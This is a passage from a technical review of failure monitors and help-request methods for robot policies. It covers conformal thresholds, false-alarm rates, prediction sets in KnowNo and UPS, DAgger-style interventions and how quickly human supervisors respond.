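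The limit also doesn't give the probability that a particular plan is good. A plan that scores 0.46 passes the 0.47 threshold, but its risk could be 1% or 30%, so the engineer still can't apply the cost rule to it.

All of this depends on exchangeability, the condition that the calibration plans and the later plans come from the same pool. A new kitchen or a retrained policy can violate this condition.

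### Most alarms can be false

Even if the monitor's error rates are exactly as promised, most of its calls to a supervisor may be unnecessary. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 plans, of which 5% are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad plans and raises a false alarm on 10% of the good ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad plans** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Good plans** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
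| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are true. Good plans are so common that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the bad plans caught. If the policy improves until just 1% of its plans are bad, the same monitor raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so a supervisor would find a real problem in one call out of twelve.

Test results can hide this effect because researchers often include many failures. The surgical study's evaluation set had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. If a monitor caught 90% of those failures and raised false alarms on 10% of the successes, 97% of its alarms would be correct.

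Calling a human may still be worthwhile despite the false alarms. The next table applies the costs from the start of this section to the 1,000 plans, again assuming that the person prevents four out of five of the losses they are asked about.

| When the robot asks | Calls | Total cost if a failure costs 200 | Total cost if a failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| When the monitor raises an alarm | 140 | 2,940 | 280 |
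| Before every plan | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,100 |

When the penalty for a failure is 10, the monitor is clearly the best option. When the penalty is 200, the monitor hardly improves on asking every time, because it misses five bad plans. Those five make up 0.58% of the 860 plans it accepts, just below the 0.625% at which a call becomes worthwhile. The comparison assumes that someone checking 1,000 plans stays as careful as someone checking 140.

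### Ten plans in a row

A robot may need ten plans to finish a task, and the monitor can misjudge any of them. If the monitor raises false alarms on 10% of good plans and its errors are independent, a task with ten good plans has only a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of finishing without an alarm. The robot interrupts someone needlessly in the other 65% of these tasks. Missed failures are less common because each plan has only a 0.5% chance of being bad and going undetected, so about 5% of ten-plan tasks contain at least one.

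But errors within a task are rarely independent, since all ten plans may involve the same unusual cup. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

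The same applies to false alarms. At a rate of 10% per plan, false alarms could interrupt anywhere from 10% of good ten-plan tasks, if the alarms all fall in the same tasks, to 100%, if no task has more than one.

Calibrating on whole tasks solves this problem. The engineer records the highest badness score from each of 19 successful tasks and sets the threshold at the second highest of those 19 scores. On average, at most 10% of successful tasks will then contain any false alarm, no matter how the errors within a task are related. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses this method and flags a run as soon as its score exceeds the threshold. Yuan and colleagues also calibrated on 80 task sequences, aiming for 85% reliability.

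Limiting false alarms per task rather than per plan takes more data, because each example is a complete task. At 10 plans per task, 19 examples contain 190 plans. The threshold is also higher. If errors were independent, a limit of 10% per task would allow false alarms on only about 1% of good plans. A higher threshold means fewer interruptions but more missed failures.

### Thresholds that change during a task

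A constant threshold has to allow for the moment when good runs look worst. If scores normally rise as the gripper touches the cup, a threshold high enough for that moment may be too high to catch trouble on the way there. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the threshold in *Foresight* follow the usual course of the score:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t, \qquad R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

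Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, and $\sigma_t$ measures how much their scores vary. $R_i$ is the largest deviation of successful run $i$ from the average, and $\hat q$ is the conformal threshold for these deviations.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 2. On the way to the cup, scores from successful runs average 0.10 with a variation of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.20. During the grasp, they average 0.40 with a variation of 0.10, so the threshold is 0.60. A score of 0.35 raises an alarm on the way to the cup but not during the grasp.

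Because $R_i$ covers the whole run, the limit on false alarms does too. Römer and colleagues tried a simpler method for FIPER that calculates a separate threshold for each moment from the scores at that moment. Their proof of a limit on false alarms over a whole run covers a constant threshold based on each run's highest score, but not these separate thresholds, because every moment adds another chance of a false alarm.

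Xu and colleagues set the threshold in FAIL-Detect similarly, as an average plus a margin. Thresholds based on successful runs, including these, don't limit how many failures are missed. The limit on false alarms in *Foresight* is also approximate, because the formula takes the average and the deviations from the same runs, which will lie slightly closer to their own average than a new run would.

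A threshold that varies with elapsed time also relies on runs keeping roughly the same pace. A robot that reaches the cup late but safely could trigger a false alarm if its grasp is judged against a lower threshold meant for another stage.

### Several options instead of one

Conformal prediction can also help a robot that chooses among several options. It produces a prediction set, a short list that contains the correct option with a chosen probability. The robot goes ahead if the list has one entry and asks a person to choose if it has several. KnowNo works this way, as does Yuan and colleagues' system.

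To calibrate the list, engineers subtract the model's confidence in the correct option from 1 for each example. If there are 19 examples and the 18th smallest result is 0.75, the list includes every option in which the model's confidence is at least 0.25.

If the model gives the handle grasp a confidence of 0.62, the rim grasp 0.30 and the side grasp 0.08, the list contains the handle and the rim, so the robot asks a human. If the model's confidence in the rim grasp were 0.20, the robot would grasp the handle without asking.

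A list with one entry can be wrong more often than the overall error rate suggests. Suppose the list includes the correct option in 95 of 100 decisions, and 40 of the lists have a single entry. All five errors could be among those 40, and the robot would then be wrong in one of every eight decisions it makes alone.

### Training a planner to ask less

Making prediction sets reliable can require a robot to ask for help constantly. If a model is often confident and wrong, calibration has to lower the confidence an action needs to enter the set, so the sets grow. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports an extreme case with Gemma3-1B, a small language model that chose a simulated robot's next action. With a target of 95% reliability, every set contained all six possible actions, so the planner asked for help at every step.

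CoFineLLM trains the model to produce shorter lists. Ordinary training rewards the model for confidence in the correct action. Wang and colleagues add a penalty that applies only if the correct action is already on the list:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; p_{\text{rival}} - \delta) & \text{if } p_{\text{correct}} \ge \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the confidence needed to enter the list, and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the model's confidence in the strongest wrong action. In the cup example, with the handle as the correct choice, the penalty is 0.30 − 0.25, or 0.05. It disappears once confidence in the rim grasp falls to 0.25. Wang and colleagues recalculate $\delta$ regularly during training because the model's confidence keeps changing. They train with a smooth approximation of the condition on $p_{\text{correct}}$, since the exact condition switches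 abruptly.

The tests used 400 tasks in a small grid world, such as picking up a yellow ball or putting it next to a red key. The table compares ordinary training with CoFineLLM at four reliability targets. A task counts as correct if the planner completes a correct plan with any help it requests.

| Target | Steps with a request (ordinary, CoFineLLM) | Tasks without any request (ordinary, CoFineLLM) | Correct tasks (ordinary, CoFineLLM) |
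|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7%, 1.0% | 76.3%, 92.2% | 96.1%, 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2%, 4.4% | 60.0%, 70.3% | 97.3%, 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7%, 9.7% | 41.2%, 49.8% | 98.7%, 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4%, 13.3% | 37.8%, 38.3% | 98.8%, 99.0% |

CoFineLLM asked for human help less often at every target, but its advantage was very small at 96%. Most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary training, which cut help requests from 100% of steps to 12.7% at the 95% target. CoFineLLM's extra penalty cut them by another 3 percentage points.

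Requests for help also add up over a task. At the 95% target, CoFineLLM asked for help on fewer than one in ten steps, but half of its tasks included at least one request.

Choosing a looser target made more difference than the new training method. When Wang and colleagues lowered CoFineLLM's target from 95% to 85%, requests for help fell from 9.7% of steps to 1.0%, while the share of correct tasks fell only from 98.7% to 97.0%. The target is a minimum, and both planners comfortably exceeded it. A team that measures how often its planner is right, instead of relying on the target, may find that the planner can ask for help much less often.

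Wang and colleagues also tested both planners, without recalibrating them, on 80 tasks in a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The ordinary planner asked for help at 11.7% of steps and CoFineLLM at 6%. Both stayed above 95% correct, although the guarantee no longer applied. The researchers demonstrated some of the plans on a small wheeled robot with an arm. All these results involve choosing among six simple actions, and the method assumes that the person picks the correct action whenever it is on the list.

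### When a person can answer only so many calls

A supervisor may have time for only 50 calls per 1,000 plans, far fewer than the 140 in the earlier example. The engineer can then raise the threshold until only the worst-scoring 5% of plans exceed it. This doesn't require labelled examples, but it doesn't limit missed failures. The 50 calls would cover all 50 bad plans only if the monitor ranked every bad plan above every good one.

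Limiting the number of calls has the same effect as raising the cost of each one. Suppose the 50 calls run out at plans with a 10% risk, and a failure costs 200. The last call is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 200, or 16, so the limit is equivalent to a cost of at least 16 per call instead of 1. If the supervisor's time costs only 1 per call, hiring a second supervisor would pay for itself.

ThriftyDAgger works within a budget of this kind. Sirius-Fleet, by Wan and colleagues, instead relaxes its thresholds as the robots' policies improve. With a fixed threshold, a growing share of the alarms would be false as bad plans became rarer.

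When calls are limited, the monitor's main job is to rank plans so that the riskiest come first. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, designed a score called CURE for this purpose. It combines three estimates for plans that a language model writes:

$$U = 1 - (1 - 0.6\,A)\,p_s + 30\,F$$

$A$ is 0 for a clear instruction and 1 for an ambiguous one, $p_s$ is the plan's predicted chance of success, and $F$ measures how unfamiliar the task is. A small network estimates $A$ and $p_s$ from the language model's internal features. $F$ comes from random network distillation, which FIPER also uses. Yin and colleagues chose the constants 0.6 and 30 by experiment.

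CURE ranked plans more accurately than KnowNo, as measured by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks plans in exact order of how often they succeed and 0 if there is no relationship. In simulated tasks of rearranging blocks and bowls, CURE scored 0.64 and KnowNo 0.30. In kitchen tasks, CURE scored 0.45 and KnowNo 0.34. CURE also scored higher on a measure of how much the success rate improves as the robot asks for more help, with 0.73 against 0.35 for the blocks and bowls and 0.53 against 0.40 in the kitchen.

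The comparison used only KnowNo's confidence in its best option, but KnowNo normally relies on prediction sets, so the result doesn't show how the two methods would compare in ordinary use. In the kitchen, just asking a language model whether the instruction was ambiguous gave a correlation of 0.43, almost as high as the full formula's. CURE also has to train on examples from the tasks it will face.

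CURE's score can rise above 1, so it isn't a probability of failure. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs calibration against real success rates. An engineer could use recorded plans and a threshold set by conformal prediction for this.

Combining the estimates also hides why a plan scored badly. Suppose a plan has a predicted success rate of 0.9 and an unfamiliarity of 0.002. $U$ is 0.16 if the instruction is clear and 0.70 if it is ambiguous. But $U$ is also 0.70 if the instruction is clear and the task is less familiar, with an unfamiliarity of 0.02. Both plans that score 0.70 would trigger a call at the same threshold, but having the user explain what they meant would help only with the ambiguous instruction.

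## What should the robot ask the human for?

When a monitor rejects a plan, the robot should ask a question if the instruction was unclear, sample another plan if this one was bad by chance, and request an intervention if the policy can't do the task. A badness score alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Asking the human for the wrong kind of help wastes effort or doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in one of two bins and the user says only "put the cup away". The user could take the controls and steer the arm to the left bin, but saying "the left one" would be enough. If the policy keeps dropping the cup in front of the left bin, however, more explanation won't improve its aim.

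### Unlucky or incapable?

A new plan costs only computing time, so the robot should usually try that before it interrupts anyone. If a share $q$ of the policy's plans are acceptable and the draws are independent, the chance that $K$ draws include no acceptable plan is

$$(1-q)^K$$

The policy in FOREWARN's cup experiment succeeded in 30% of trials without a monitor. At that rate, a single plan would fail 70% of the time, but ten plans would all fail only about 3% of the time. If only 5% of a policy's plans were acceptable, all ten would fail 60% of the time. Ten bad plans in a row therefore suggest that the policy rarely succeeds at the task, but they don't show that it never could. Either way, the robot probably needs help. It can't keep sampling plans indefinitely, because each extra plan is another chance for the monitor to approve a bad one by mistake.

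### Ask when more than one option remains

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo's rule that the robot should ask for help whenever more than one option remains. They knew of no earlier work that applied conformal prediction to planning in language.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, the user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here", and has the model choose a letter. It treats the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that step. The method uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so a long correct step could score worse than a short wrong one.

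A conformal threshold then removes the unlikely options. If both bowls remain, the robot asks which one the user means. If E is the right answer, the person supplies the missing step. If the right answer isn't on the list, the person stops the robot.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a fixed level. They tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo so that they could compare the two systems' requests for help.

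| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help made a large difference to the plans, but the robot asked often. In the toy food test, 92% of KnowNo's trials included at least one request, even though the target accuracy was only 75%. The robot might ask less with a better language model. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E, KnowNo still met its target in the kitchen but asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

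The kitchen results also show the limit of asking the human only which plan to choose. KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%, so roughly one correct plan in eight failed. These failures fall outside KnowNo's guarantee, which assumes that the robot can carry out each step. Option E only covers steps that the language model didn't think of, so it doesn't help when the robot lacks a skill.

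### Ten plans and "none of the above"

Yuan and colleagues address this gap with uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), which builds the options from movements the policy has proposed. It includes an option such as "put the cup in the left bin" only if at least one sampled plan is predicted to do that.

The policy proposes ten plans. As in FOREWARN, a world model predicts each plan's outcome and a VLM describes it in a sentence, which Yuan and colleagues call a narration. UPS merges plans with equivalent narrations, which may leave only two or three options. It then adds "none of the above" and has another VLM give each option a probability. UPS does this twice in the cup task, before grasping and before placing, and three times in a task where the robot inserts a block into a hole.

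Sampling ten plans at once solves most cases where the policy draws a bad plan by chance, without human help. The "none" option is for cases where the policy can't do the task.

### Working out what the user might mean

The VLM's probabilities need adjusting before they are useful. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten plans put the block in the right-hand hole. If the program has the VLM choose among these plans, the VLM picks the right-hand hole with high confidence, although the user may be left-handed.

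Yuan and colleagues therefore split the judgement into two parts. The VLM first lists what the user might want and how likely each possibility is. It then rates the options separately for each possibility. The final probability of option $y$ is

$$P(y \mid \ell, \mathcal{L}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \ell, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the instruction, $\ell$ is the set of narrations, and $\theta$ is one possible intention.

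The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Possible intention | Probability | Right-hole plan | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hole | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Left hole | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.59** | **0.41** |

If an option needs a probability of at least 0.35 to stay on the list, both options stay and the robot asks. But the result depends heavily on the first column of numbers. If the VLM assumed that 90% of users were right-handed, "none" would fall to 0.14 and drop off the list. The robot would use the right hole without asking, which would be wrong for every left-handed user.

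In the paper's tests, the split worked better than having the VLM state its confidence directly, which gave poorly calibrated answers. It also worked better than having the VLM reason step by step first, which made the VLM treat almost everything as ambiguous, so the robot asked questions in nearly every case.

UPS also defines a complete list more strictly than KnowNo. When several steps are acceptable, UPS's list has to include all of them rather than at least one, so calibration uses the acceptable option in which the VLM has the least confidence. This makes sense if the user has an unstated preference, but if a thirsty user would be happy with either Coke or Sprite, it only adds a question. Yuan and colleagues classify the instruction "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable" as ambiguous, but a user who said that might be annoyed to be asked which bin.

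### Which list leads to which response?

UPS chooses its response from the options that remain after the conformal threshold.

| Options left | What UPS does |
|---|---|
| One plan | Executes it |
| Several plans | Asks a question |
| Only "none of the above" | Requests an intervention |
| A plan and "none of the above" | Asks a question |
| Nothing | Not specified |

After the user answers a question, the VLM rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and UPS checks the options again. This process repeats until one option is left.

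Asking the user a question is a good response to a mixture of a plan and "none" if the robot is unsure what the user wants. In the block example, the robot executes the right-hole plan if the user answers "right", and requests an intervention if the user answers "left", because only "none" remains.

But a mixture can also arise when the instruction is clear. Suppose the user has asked for the left bin, and the narration describes the cup as resting on the bin's edge. The VLM may be unsure whether that counts as success, and asking the user which bin they want won't settle it. The intent formula could distinguish this case from an ambiguous instruction. If different intentions favour different options, the robot should ask the user what they want. If one intention is almost certain and the VLM is still split between a plan and "none", the robot should sample more plans or let a person look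 at the predicted outcome.

The list can be empty when the VLM splits its confidence among several options. With a threshold of 0.30, four options at 0.25 each would all drop out. An empty list can't contain the right answer, so it always counts as one of the errors that calibration allows. The robot shouldn't execute the top-rated plan, because the VLM has little confidence in any of them. It is safer to follow KnowNo's rule, under which the robot calls a person whenever the list doesn't have exactly one entry, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

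When the only answer is "none", UPS picks one of the ten plans at random and has a person correct the movement as it goes wrong. That is reasonable with a wooden block, but a robot holding a full cup should probably stay still until the person has the controls.

### How well did the three responses work?

Yuan and colleagues calibrated UPS on 80 cases per task, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones. For their 85% target, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the 69th smallest of the 80 scores.

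They then tested the method on 40 cases, again half clear and half ambiguous, and report that the lists contained all the right options at least 85% of the time. The evidence is weakest for incapable policies. In the cup task, only one clear test case had no suitable grasp among the ten plans, and only five had no suitable placement. The real-robot tests also used instructions from the same lists as the calibration cases, so they don't show how well UPS works with new wording.

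The next table gives the share of trials in which the real robot completed the task as the user wanted. Each cell gives the result for clear instructions first and ambiguous ones second, with 20 trials of each.

| System | Cup | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35%, 35% | 30%, 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80%, 50% | 65%, 40% |
| UPS with questions | 85%, 65% | 70%, 55% |
| UPS after learning from interventions | 90%, 80% | 75%, 70% |

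UPS led FOREWARN by one trial in 20 when instructions were clear and by three when they were ambiguous. In simulation, UPS did slightly worse with clear instructions, at 60% against FOREWARN's 65%.

Success rates understate the benefit because they don't count a justified call for help as a success. In the 20 ambiguous cup trials, FOREWARN executed a plan that failed in eight trials, while UPS did so in two and correctly requested an intervention in five. These counts matter more than the success rate to a user who cares more about broken cups than about interruptions.

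### The guarantee covers the descriptions

According to the paper's theorem, UPS's list contains every correct option with a probability of at least 85% if the narrations accurately describe what the plans would do. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect predictions and complete, correct narrations.

This is a large assumption because, as in FOREWARN, the final judgement can't detect a wrong prediction or description. The theorem covers errors in matching descriptions to a request, not errors in the descriptions. If the matching were right 85% of the time and the descriptions 80% of the time, with independent errors, both would be right only 68% of the time. Yuan and colleagues blame the world model for the lower success rates in simulation and in the block task, where small errors in contact matter.

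Narrations can also be correct but incomplete. For the cup task, the narration prompt contains hand-written rules for reading the images, such as counting a grasp as successful if the wrist camera shows only part of the cup's rim. The placement narration covers which bin the cup is in and whether it is upright. Some of the test instructions mention that the cup contains water, but a narration in this form wouldn't show that the robot had spilled half of it on the way.

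### Who decides when a person takes over?

Requests for intervention come from older research on training robots. A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger, a method from 2011, therefore lets the policy act, records what an expert would have done in the situations the policy reaches, and retrains it on the enlarged dataset.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the human decide when to take over and then give them full control. They argue that people otherwise give poor corrections, because the machine seems to respond late to their commands. In simulated and real driving, the method did better than DAgger and plain imitation. Wan and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger also uses the moments when the driver took over to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so the trained policy can flag similar situations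 by itself. However, a person has to watch all the time during training.

EnsembleDAgger automates the decision. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several copies of a policy and let them act only if

$$\lVert \bar a - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

Here $\bar a$ is the copies' average action, $\sigma^2$ measures how much their actions differ, and $\tau$ and $\chi$ are thresholds. The second condition matters because a small deviation from the expert may be harmless in open space but dangerous near a wall. Menda and colleagues assume that experts avoid dangerous places, so the copies will have little training data there and their actions will tend to differ.

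The first condition needs the expert's own action. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes a version in which the expert supplies one at every step, which avoids any delay in taking over but gives a human expert no rest. A robot that has to decide for itself when to call can use only the disagreement. Menda and colleagues tested their method in simulation, on a pendulum and a running robot.

The method also assumes that the expert mostly does a task in one way. If half the copies aim for one bin and half for the other, they disagree strongly even though every copy has a good plan. A robot that calls for help because of this disagreement will ask the human to take over when, at most, it needs to be told which bin to use.

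### Limiting the number of requests

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that familiar situations can also be dangerous. Threading a ring over a peg is difficult even for a robot that has seen it done many times. They therefore combine disagreement among copies, which they call novelty, with a learned estimate of risk:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a)$$

$\hat Q$ estimates the chance that the policy will reach the goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting later success for less. The robot requests a takeover if the novelty or the risk exceeds its threshold.

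The user chooses how often the robot may ask, and ThriftyDAgger uses the states visited so far to set its novelty and risk thresholds to match that limit. In a simulated ring-and-peg task with a limit of 1% of time steps, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Each rate is close to the limit, but their sum is almost twice it.

The robot regains control only when the policy's action is close to the human's and the risk is below its median. This condition is much stricter than the one for keeping control. It makes interventions longer but prevents control from switching rapidly between the robot and the human.

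After training on these interventions, the policy completed the ring-and-peg task without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 49 for versions of ThriftyDAgger without novelty or without risk. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help.

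The limit applies to the number of requests, not to the work involved. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the cost of switching attention to the robot and back, and $I$ is the number of actions the person performs per takeover. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful run, and HG-DAgger needed 1.49 and 20.3. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch costs as much as about 38 actions. That is plausible for someone busy with other work, but not for someone who is already watching the robot.

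Hoque and colleagues tested the first situation in a study with ten people. Each person supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots continuously instead of playing. The numbers are averages per session.

| Method | Takeovers | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
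| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the human's. ThriftyDAgger did better on every measure, including against HG-DAgger, which lets people choose when to step in. Participants reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger or HG-DAgger. Monitoring three robots at once is difficult, so people may do better when the robot asks for help at sensible moments than when they decide when to look. This evidence is limited because it comes from only ten people and one simulated task.

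### Asking someone to look

A robot can also ask for less than a takeover. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system for fleets of robots in which an alarm alerts a person to watch. The person then decides whether to take the controls, so a false alarm requires only a glance.

Sirius-Fleet predicts several possible futures with a world model, then uses a classifier to check them for signs of failure and a distance measure to check them for unfamiliar scenes. Liu and colleagues loosen the distance threshold for tasks in which people rarely intervene and tighten it for tasks in which they often do. With human help, the system succeeded more than 95% of the time on average across 12 simulated and 10 real tasks.

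Sirius-Fleet's world model predicts the future from past camera images and doesn't receive the proposed actions, so two different plans in the same scene would get the same forecast. The system can detect that a robot is heading for trouble, but not whether another plan would avoid it. It therefore can't distinguish a policy that happened to produce a bad plan from one that can't produce a good plan.

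### Which robot needed the least help?

Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger by the share of time steps in which a person intervened, averaged over runs.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

UPS had the lowest rate in all three tasks, and EnsembleDAgger had the highest. One would expect this when the policy knows two good ways to do each task and EnsembleDAgger treats disagreement between them as a problem.

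UPS's lead over HG-DAgger on the real robot is less certain, because a question counts as one step of human effort, and a step lasts only a fraction of a second, which is too short to read and answer a question. If a run lasts 20 seconds and the user spends two seconds answering a question in half of the runs, counting that time would add 0.05 to UPS's rate. The rate would then be 0.11 for the cup and 0.10 for the block, both above HG-DAgger's. But HG-DAgger's figures leave out the time a person spends watching the robot without touching the controls. If both kinds of time were counted, UPS would probably have a much lower rate than HG-DAgger.

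### Learning from the corrections

An intervention can improve the robot's policy, whereas an answer to a question helps with only one task. The simplest method is to add the human's actions to the training data. ThriftyDAgger retrains its policy on them after every run and updates its risk estimate to match the new policy.

Sirius-Fleet also trains its failure classifier on interventions, by labelling the moments just before each takeover as failures. Nobody has to annotate anything, but the monitor may not learn from the failures it misses. People supervise every run in the first round. After that, they look only when the monitor raises an alarm, so a missed failure doesn't get labelled because nobody takes over.

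Retraining can also damage what the policy already does well. If all the corrections happen to involve the left bin, the new policy may forget the right one. UPS therefore leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a small additional network, called a residual policy, to predict the difference

$$\Delta a = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{policy}}$$

The original policy keeps computing actions while the person steers, so the person's action and the policy's action are both available at every step. Another network learns when a correction is necessary. After training, five of the ten plans can include corrections and the other five come from the original policy alone, so UPS can still choose an unmodified plan if the corrections are wrong.

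In both real tasks, the corrections raised UPS's success rate by 5 percentage points with clear instructions and by 15 with ambiguous ones. Yuan and colleagues gave each method the same number of corrected runs, and UPS did much better than the others. In the cup task, it reached 90% with clear instructions and 80% with ambiguous ones, compared with 50% and 55% for HG-DAgger. But most of that gap existed before any learning, because UPS chooses among ten plans and asks questions. HG-DAgger started from the policy's 35%, and its corrections added 15 and 20 points, more than UPS's did. In the block task, they added 0 and 10, fewer than UPS's. The results therefore support choosing among plans more strongly than they support how UPS chooses when to collect corrections.

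### Why the monitor needs recalibrating

Retraining the policy breaks exchangeability and makes some labels in the old calibration cases wrong. In 10 of the 40 clear calibration cases for the cup, none of the original policy's plans put the cup in the bin the user wanted, so the right answer was "none of the above". If the corrections teach the policy to reach that bin, the right answer becomes one of its plans. A monitor with the old threshold may then request interventions that the robot no longer needs, or accept kinds of mistakes that the calibration cases didn't include.

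Yuan and colleagues recalibrate UPS after training the residual policy, but the cup results suggest that the monitor may still become less reliable when the policy changes. Before the corrections, UPS executed a failing plan in 3 of 40 trials and correctly requested an intervention in 6. Afterwards, it executed a failing plan in 6 trials and never correctly requested an intervention. In simulation, the number of failing plans it executed fell from 6 to 4. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but the success rate improved in both cases, so a team that checked only that rate would miss the increase in executed failing plans in the cup trials.

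Recalibration also takes human time. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples for KnowNo, or 36 seconds each. At that speed, 80 cases would take 48 minutes after every round of training, and UPS would take longer because the robot must carry out the correct action before the next stage of each case. ThriftyDAgger avoids this labelling by recomputing its thresholds from the states the robot has visited. That keeps the number of requests near the chosen limit but leaves the rate of missed failures unknown.

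## Does the human's help arrive in time, and is it right?

A person can often answer a robot's call within seconds, but delays grow quickly when many robots call at once. A quick answer can also be wrong. Much of the evidence comes from driverless vehicles and simulated search robots, so it applies only loosely to a robot arm handling a cup.

Help arrives in time if

$$t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{orient}} + t_{\text{decide}} < t_{\text{left}}$$

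Here $t_{\text{link}}$ is the time the signals take to travel, $t_{\text{queue}}$ is the wait for a free person, $t_{\text{orient}}$ is the time that person needs to understand the scene, and $t_{\text{decide}}$ is the time they need to answer. $t_{\text{left}}$ is how long the robot can wait before help becomes useless.

### Working out what is going on

A supervisor is usually doing something else when a call arrives. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), an expert points out that remote operation is profitable only if operators do other tasks between calls, such as monitoring the fleet. Operators therefore start each call knowing little about the scene.

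Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, measured how long people take to get oriented after switching to a robot. They had 30 people supervise six simulated robots that were searching an office building for victims. To mark a victim on the map, a person had to select the robot that could see the victim, find that robot on the map, and work out which way its camera was facing. Some drove the robot a little to see which way it moved. People took 15 to 18 seconds on average from selecting the robot to marking the victim.

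The figure includes placing the mark, so orientation alone takes less time. A supervisor who sees one arm from a fixed camera should also need less time than someone who must locate a moving robot in a building. But even a third of that figure would be longer than the four-second plan in the cup experiment.

Good equipment can shorten the delay. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports a test of a workstation for assisting driverless vehicles. The 34 participants had professional backgrounds that met the German legal criteria for the job. They understood the simulated scenes well enough and resolved them quickly, even while doing a second task.

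More automation can reduce people's awareness of the robots they supervise. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (Sycara, 2011) reviews experiments in which automatic path planning helped people find and locate targets. However, the timing data suggested that people had become slightly less aware of where the robots were and which way they faced.

### Do people respond to alarms?

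In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, each robot got stuck at certain points, and a person had to drive it out. Participants did one 15-minute session with no alarms, one with a list of every stuck robot, and one with alarms shown one at a time, oldest first.

With the full list of alarms, stuck robots waited a combined 933 seconds for someone to select them, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. Six robots ran for 15 minutes, or 5,400 robot-seconds in total, so they spent about 17% of their time stuck and unattended with the list and 22% without alarms. Showing one alarm at a time gave a combined wait of 1,120 seconds, not clearly better than no alarms.

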